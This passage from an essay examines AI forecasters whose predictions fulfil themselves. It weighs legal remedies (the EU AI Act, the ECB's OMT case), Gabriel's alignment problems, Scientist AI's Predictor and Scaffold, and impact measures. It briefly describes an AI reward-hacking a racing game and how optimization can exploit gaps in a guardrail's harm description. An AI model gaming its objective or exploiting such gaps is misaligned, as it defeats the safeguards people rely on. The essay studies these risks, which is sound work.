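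Holistic AI's *Article 113* reproduces the amended timetable, under which the Act applies from 2 August 2026 with some exceptions, none of which names Article 86. However, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk, and the duties attached to them, until 2 December 2027. Article 86 is therefore formally in force, but it is doubtful that anyone can do much with it before then. Even after that date, systems already on the market will generally come under the Act's high-risk rules only if their design changes significantly, although providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

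The builder would gain little from Article 86 of the EU AI Act, even once it applies. Annex III doesn't list national investment forecasts among its uses, and no organisation has used the forecast to make a decision about her. If she did qualify, she would have a right to an explanation but not to a different forecast.

Rights about individual decisions can matter more when a self-fulfilling belief takes effect through those decisions. In the numerical example of Coate and Loury's labour market, employers who believed that half of a group had trained refused the better job to the half of trained workers whose test results were unclear. If these workers could appeal and prove that they had trained, trained workers would always get the job and untrained workers never would. Training would then be worth 1 instead of 0.5, so everyone in the group would train, and a forecast that half would train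 would no longer come true.

In that case, appeals would have removed the bad fixed point without anyone disputing the forecast. The calculation assumes that workers know about the appeals in advance, that appeals cost nothing, and that a reviewer can establish what the employer's test could not. Many real appeals don't meet these conditions. The builder in region B has no comparable decision to appeal.

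### A challenge to the European Central Bank

Citizens have occasionally been able to go to court over an announcement that moved a whole economy. The best precedent is the European Central Bank's Outright Monetary Transactions (OMT) programme, which the bank announced on 6 September 2012, six weeks after Mario Draghi's "whatever it takes" speech.

Investors were then demanding high interest rates to lend to several euro-area governments. The economist Paul De Grauwe had argued in 2011 that both high and low rates could be self-fulfilling. If investors expect a government to default, they demand higher interest, and the extra cost makes default more likely. For a government whose debt equals 120% of national income, each extra percentage point of interest eventually costs 1.2% of national income a year. If investors expect the government to pay, its interest rate stays low and it can pay.

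EU Law Radar's *Case C-62/14, Gauweiler* explains that the OMT programme would let the euro area's central banks buy unlimited amounts of selected governments' bonds. They never bought any, according to Agence Europe's *Court of Justice of EU rules OMT programme compatible with treaties* (2015). But Carlo Altavilla, Domenico Giannone and Michele Lenza estimated that the OMT announcements alone lowered the interest rate on two-year Italian and Spanish government bonds by about 2 percentage points and left German and French rates unchanged. Their economic model also implied more output and lending in Italy and Spain, with only small effects in Germany and France.

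These estimates suggest large gains for some countries and no immediate loss for the others. The critics worried more about risk. If a government defaulted after the central banks had bought its bonds, taxpayers elsewhere, including in Germany, could bear part of the loss without their parliaments having voted for it. Peter Gauweiler, a German politician, and other citizens took the case to Germany's Constitutional Court. According to EU Law Radar, they objected that the bank would buy only some countries' bonds and that tying purchases to political conditions would compromise its independence.

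German constitutional law gave them a legal route that the builder lacks. They could argue that a European institution had undermined their right to vote by exceeding its powers, without showing that anyone had made a decision about them personally. The Constitutional Court provisionally took their side and, for the first time, referred a case to the EU Court of Justice. Following Germany's central bank, it also questioned whether anyone could separate the part of an interest rate that reflects groundless fear from the part that reflects a government's real weakness. In forecasting terms, it doubted that anyone could show there was a second fixed point.

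The EU court upheld the programme on 16 June 2015. The *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2015) examined whether the bank had acted within its powers over monetary policy, whether the programme was proportionate, and whether it broke the treaty's ban on financing governments. The court did not set out to decide whether low rates in Italy were worth the risk to German taxpayers. It said in a press summary, *The OMT programme announced by the ECB in September 2012 is compatible* (2015), that the bank needed "broad discretion" because it had to make technical choices, forecasts and complex assessments.

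This was more than an audit, since proportionality requires some comparison of a measure's drawbacks with its aims, but it left most of the judgment to the bank. Hinarejos, in *Gauweiler and the Outright Monetary Transactions Programme*, notes that the approval depended on the bank observing safeguards if it used the programme. The German court accepted the result in June 2016 but allowed the German central bank to participate only under certain conditions, including that purchases be limited in volume and not announced in advance.

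The challengers therefore got published reasons, a hearing and some limits, but only after the announcement had taken effect. The EU court ruled more than two and a half years after bond markets had moved. A builder who waited that long would have faced at least two annual forecasts of 0.9. The case could also have affected the outcome. If investors had come to expect the courts to strike down the programme, they would have trusted the promise less, and rates might have risen again before any judgment.

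OMT is an imperfect guide to forecasts because it was a promise that the European Central Bank had the money to keep. Investors had less reason to fear default once they knew that a buyer with unlimited euros stood ready. The promise changed the reaction function, so a forecast of very high rates would probably no longer have come true. An AI that announces 0.9 does not change the reaction function and only picks one of its fixed points. A court that struck down OMT might therefore have brought back the bad outcome, but a body that overruled the AI before release could have it announce 0.4 instead.

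The builder also lacks the legal grounds that Gauweiler had. The European Central Bank is a public institution, and courts can enforce the limits that treaties set on its powers, so Gauweiler could ask whether it had gone beyond what governments had authorised it to do. Nobody authorised the private AI developer to choose between the regions, so it has no such mandate to exceed. Before the builder could bring a similar case, a legislature would have to say which rules the developer may use to select a forecast, and give residents of both regions the right to enforce those limits.

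## Does the choice raise the whole question of what values an AI should serve?

A legislature that told the developer how to choose between 0.4 and 0.9 would settle how one AI treats two regions on one question. The same AI might also forecast house prices, school applications and peace talks, and any of these forecasts could have several fixed points. The legislature could write a rule for each subject as it came up, or it could try to say in advance which outcomes the AI should prefer on every subject. The second option would amount to choosing the AI's *alignment target*, meaning the values, goals or instructions that people want an AI system to serve. Choosing one is notoriously hard, and an AI that only predicts was appealing partly because it seemed not to need one.

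### Two problems called alignment

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, separates two problems. The *technical* problem is how to build an AI that reliably follows a given set of values. The *normative* problem is which values, if any, to give it. Gabriel mentions an AI that learned to play the racing game CoastRunners by going round in circles, earning a high score without finishing the race. That was a technical failure, since everyone knew what the AI should have done. The regions' dispute over the investment forecast is normative, because an AI could carry out either region's wishes perfectly.

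Gabriel doubts that researchers can neatly separate the technical problem from the choice of values, as some hope to do by solving the technical problem first and loading in whatever values people agree on later. Reinforcement learning, for example, trains an AI to maximise its total reward over time, which resembles utilitarianism. It is less clear how to train such a system to respect a right that nobody may override for the general good. A forecaster that scores outcomes and announces the highest also leans towards utilitarianism. Its programmers can write "largest total welfare" in one line of code, but before they can stop it taking from region B what its residents have a right to, somebody has to say what that right is.

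Gabriel lists six things an AI might align with: instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, ideal preferences, interests and values. Instructions and intentions largely determine what an AI should do in everyday tasks. They don't help it choose an investment forecast, because any of the three fixed points gives a user who asks for region A's share what they asked for and what they meant. The AI would also have to consider what people prefer or what is good for them, and the two regions differ on that.

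Gabriel thinks theorists should look for fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse on reflection, rather than try to identify the one true moral theory. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) warns that merely recognising a normative side to alignment doesn't settle which values to prioritise or why. It also treats alignment as a class of problems rather than a single one. If that is right, forecasting might raise only some of them.

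### Why prediction seemed to avoid the normative problem

Bengio suggested in *AI Scientists* that there may be a way to build immensely useful systems that "completely avoid the issue of AI alignment". These systems would propose theories about the world without acting in it. The idea is plausible because the right answer to most factual questions doesn't depend on what anybody wants. Two honest, equally informed AIs with opposite values would give the same chance of rain in Montréal, so nobody would need to choose between their values.

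When forecasts are self-fulfilling, two AIs could announce probabilities of 0.4 and 0.9 for the same event and both be right. The Scientist AI design leaves the choice between such forecasts to the Scaffold, and LawZero considers the Predictor's indifference to moral principles a strength.

A user could ask the Predictor how likely the statement "0.6 is the best of the three outcomes" is to be true, but Bengio and colleagues record disputed moral claims in the training data only as things that people have said. Their case for accuracy covers statements with a definite truth value, and even if moral claims have one, they offer no guarantee that the system would converge on the moral truth. The Predictor could answer a related factual question, such as how many residents would accept 0.6 after hearing both sides. A parliament might find that useful, but it would still have to decide whether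 the residents' acceptance is the right test.

### The strong claim

The case for thinking that prediction brings in the whole normative problem has four steps:

1. An AI that answers any question will meet sets of fixed points that its designers never foresaw.
2. To announce the best fixed point every time, it needs a rule that names a winner from any such set.
3. If the rule is consistent, so that removing a losing option never changes the winner, it amounts to a ranking of all the outcomes that forecasts can bring about.
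4. An AI that always picks the highest available outcome in a ranking is serving the values behind that ranking, so the ranking is its alignment target.

In the third step, the rule chooses between every possible pair of outcomes. Its choices can never form a circle in which X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X. If they did, the rule would still have to pick one of the three, say X. Removing Y, which lost, should leave X as the winner, but Z beats X. Without circles, the choices rank all the outcomes from best to worst.

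Some rules need no overall ranking because they choose inconsistently. For example, if the AI scores each region's welfare from 0 to 1, it selects 0.6 from all three forecasts, but 0.6 ties with 0.4 once 0.9 is removed. The drawback is that a forecast nobody will announce affects which one the AI announces.

In the design proposed by Bengio and colleagues, humans describe the harmful event H. They come close to the strong claim when they concede that describing H well enough to withstand "optimization pressure" would "arguably already solve the alignment problem". Optimization pressure comes from searching many options for the one that scores best, and such a search tends to find options where the description differs from what its author intended. If H is "a bank fails", the forecast with the lowest chance of H might be one that leads a government to prop up banks with money meant for hospitals.

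They reply that the description of H doesn't need to be perfect, because in their design H affects only the guardrail and their own analysis of the system. A careless description would make the guardrail miss some cases, but the Predictor never searches for those gaps, because training never rewards it for making H less likely.

This is a good reply for the Predictor, with a small qualification. Bengio and colleagues require that training give at least a minimum weight to questions about H, so H affects which questions the Predictor practises on, but the evidence still determines which answers count as right. The reply is weaker for the Scaffold, which may choose the fixed point with the lowest predicted chance of H. That uses H to rank forecasts as well as to reject them, and the more fixed points the Scaffold compares, the more likely it is to choose one that ranks well only because of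 a gap in H. With only two or three to compare, this risk is slight.

### What a single forecast requires

A forecaster can choose only among outcomes that would come true if announced. For example, it can end poverty with a forecast only if people would respond in a way that ended poverty. An AI agent with the goal of maximising total welfare could raise money, build factories or coerce people, but a forecaster with the same goal can do no more than announce 0.9 in the investment case. If total welfare is a bad goal, the harm is serious but limited, because region B ends up with 1 instead of 4.

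Choosing the best of three outcomes also takes only two comparisons. A parliament can compare 0.6 with 0.4, then the better of the two with 0.9, without having any opinion about house prices or peace talks. The strong claim assumes that somebody must write the rule before anyone knows which outcomes will be available. That is true of an AI that answers thousands of questions a day without consulting anyone, but not of an annual forecast that a parliament can discuss first.

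A harm filter requires even less, since it only sorts outcomes into acceptable and unacceptable. Gabriel similarly distinguishes *minimalist* alignment, which ties an AI to some plausible set of human values and avoids unsafe outcomes, from *maximalist* alignment, which aims for the correct or best set of values for a whole society. Gabriel thinks we may eventually have to go beyond minimalist alignment, because an AI could be safe and reliable but still far from what is best. In the investment case, setting a floor of 2 on each region's welfare is minimalist, while preferring the better of the two remaining forecasts goes a little further.

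When a question has only one fixed point, the AI has nothing to rank. How often that happens depends partly on how many people listen to the AI. For example, only some investors might trust it, while the rest invest as they would have with no forecast, sending 55% of their money to region A.

| Share of money that follows the forecast | Fixed points |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.56 |
| 50% | 0.475 and 0.575 |
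| 100% | 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 |

Under these assumptions, there is only one fixed point until a third of the money follows the forecast, and the high fixed point appears only at about 57%. Reach has the same effect as trust, because an investor who never hears the forecast acts like one who ignores it. A developer could therefore release an AI that has only one fixed point and so nothing to choose, and find a few years later that it decides where half of the country's new investment goes, even though nobody has changed the code.

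### Twenty small choices

An AI with a wide audience would make many such choices. If it answers twenty independent questions with two fixed points each, it chooses among 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations of forecasts.

Suppose each of the twenty questions has the same stakes as the choice between 0.4 and 0.6, so the higher forecast gives region A 3 more and region B 1 less. Region B starts with a welfare of 30, and everyone agrees that it must not fall below 15. No single forecast brings it near that limit. If the AI tossed a coin each time, region B would fall below 15 only if region A won at least sixteen of the twenty tosses, which happens in 6,196 of the possible combinations, or about 0.6%. If the AI always announced the forecast with the larger total, region A would win all twenty and region B would end up with 10. That rule would in effect be a policy of favoring region A, even if nobody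 wrote it as one.

A limit on the whole series, which Bengio and colleagues require for H, would prevent that result, but it would rule out only those 6,196 combinations and leave more than a million. An AI that maximised the total within the limit would favour region A fifteen times and region B five times, and there are 15,504 ways to choose the five questions that favour region B. If the filter stepped in only once the limit was reached, region A would win the first fifteen questions and region B the last five, so the order in which people happened to ask would decide which region got the railway.

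The number of value judgments depends on whether the questions interact. If they don't, twenty comparisons are enough, and a committee could make them in an afternoon. But a university may be worth more to a region that also gets the railway, so the two choices have to be judged together. In the worst case, finding the best combination would then take 1,048,575 comparisons, too many for people to make one at a time. Somebody would have to write a formula that scores any combination, which is the ranking the strong claim describes.

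Bengio and colleagues give an example in which a series of accurate forecasts could move a marker a long way. The marker moves one step left or right in each round, and the chance that it moves right equals the forecast, provided the forecast is between 25% and 75%, so every number in that range is a fixed point. Over 100 rounds, a forecaster that always announced 75% would move the marker about 50 places to the right, and one that always announced 25% would move it about 50 places to the left, though both would be accurate in every round.

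The example is meant to show what the training conditions rule out. A Predictor that treats left and right alike, as the symmetry condition requires in this case, cannot steer the marker towards a point on one side. It could still pull the marker back towards the middle, because that treats both sides alike. The condition applies only to the Predictor, so a Scaffold coded to announce "75%" could still move the marker.

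Longer horizons add to the problem, because this year's forecast can change which forecasts would come true next year. With three fixed points each year, there are 59,049 possible sequences over ten years, or more or fewer if early choices change how many are available later. An AI that looked only one year ahead could ignore this, but one that announced a forecast of 0.4 this year because of what it would make possible in a decade would be planning. It would need a view of which outcomes to aim for over the decade. Bengio and colleagues accept that a Scaffold can make the whole system an agent even if the Predictor is not one. A Scaffold that chose forecasts in this way would need an alignment target, much as any other agent would.

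### The earlier debate about impact measures

AI safety researchers had already argued about whether a safeguard could work without values. One such safeguard, an *impact measure*, penalises an AI for changing the world more than its task requires. Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist at DeepMind, gave a standard example in an interview with AXRP (2021), an AI safety podcast. A robot crossing a room should not break a vase it could easily walk around.

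Krakovna's measure, *relative reachability*, compares the situations the robot could still bring about after acting with those it could have brought about had it done nothing. Breaking the vase puts every situation with an intact vase out of reach, so the measure penalises it. Alex Turner's related measure, *attainable utility preservation*, penalises actions that greatly change an AI's ability to achieve a range of other goals. Neither measure starts from a list of what people care about. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends Turner's measure by adjusting the penalty's strength as the system runs, with guarantees on how often violations occur.

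Critics doubted that any measure could be free of values, prevent every catastrophe and still let an AI do useful work. Two of the three are easy to get, since a penalty that forbids all action needs no values and prevents every catastrophe the AI might cause. The podcast's host, Daniel Filan, used the weather to illustrate the difficulty. A butterfly that flaps its wings may change all of next year's weather, and so may somebody who steers a hurricane into a city. Only the hurricane seems to count as a side effect, and the obvious reason is that people care about the city.

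Krakovna largely agreed that a useful measure probably can't be independent of values, and credited the point to the researcher Rohin Shah. But Krakovna didn't think this mattered much, because designers can build some human preferences into the measure. Doing so might not be easier than teaching an AI human values in general, though a separate impact penalty could at least be easier for people to inspect. Krakovna described the aim as "minimalistic value alignment", which is close to Gabriel's minimalist kind.

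Evan Hubinger was more sceptical, arguing in *Impact measurement and value-neutrality verification* that an impact measure could make an AI's training objective safe only if it captured "basically everything you might care about", in which case it was hard to see what the measure added. A reply in the online discussion *best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures* argues more generally that splitting a problem in two helps only if each part can be solved without the other, and that impact measures don't seem to be separable from the rest of alignment.

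Turner's best answer relies on a distinction between kinds of catastrophe. On the website TurnTrout, Turner calls an event an *objective* catastrophe if it destroys many different agents' ability to get what they want, as an asteroid strike would. Other catastrophes depend on one agent's peculiar values. A tied shoelace would be a catastrophe for a being that cares only about a universe in which nobody has ever tied one. Turner argues that most human catastrophes are objective, because people who still have energy, resources and time can usually build something they value. A measure could then prevent most disasters even if it encoded little about human values. Turner leaves out the risks that arise when many people deploy similar systems, and also grants that there may be no simple, airtight formula for the measure.

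Both sides are partly right about forecasts. A banking collapse makes almost everybody's plans harder, so a filter with little information about values could reject a forecast that would cause one. But a forecast of 0.9 makes region A's plans easier and region B's harder, and counting the plans it makes harder doesn't determine which plans matter more.

An impact penalty would still select an investment forecast. Silence gives region A a welfare of 6.25 and region B 3.25. Compared with silence, a forecast of 0.4 changes a region's welfare by 1.5 on average, 0.6 by 0.5 and 0.9 by 3, so the penalty favours 0.6. If the designers instead compare with last year, when the AI announced 0.9, repeating 0.9 changes nothing, so the penalty favours that. A forecast that changes little from a bad starting point still leads to a bad outcome, and *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that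 research on side effects uses the baseline to measure and limit change, not to judge how well an AI performs.

Scientist AI only partly passes the test in that online discussion, which is whether the parts of a problem can be solved separately. Its designers can train the Predictor without deciding how much region B's welfare matters, so they have separated prediction from that part of the normative problem. But to write the Scaffold's rule for choosing between 0.4 and 0.9, they must decide how much that welfare matters, leave the decision to somebody else, or adopt a rule that ignores welfare and justify it.

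### When each part of the normative problem enters

How much of the normative problem a forecaster faces depends on its audience, the available fixed points and the number of related choices.

| Circumstances | What somebody has to decide |
|---|---|
| There is one fixed point | Whether to publish it, since it may be harmful |
| Only some fixed points carry a harm that everyone rejects | Which harms count, and how likely is too likely |
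| One fixed point is better for everyone | Who counts as "everyone" |
| The remaining fixed points favour different groups | How to weigh those groups' claims on this question |
| Many separate questions affect the same groups | How to share gains and losses across the whole series |
| A trusted AI makes many connected choices over a long period | How to rank whole futures, or who should choose between them |

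Only the last case comes close to the full problem of choosing an alignment target. Even then, the AI needs to rank only the futures its forecasts can bring about. An AI that could also spend money, sign contracts or write laws would have more futures to rank, and a mistake in its ranking could do more damage.
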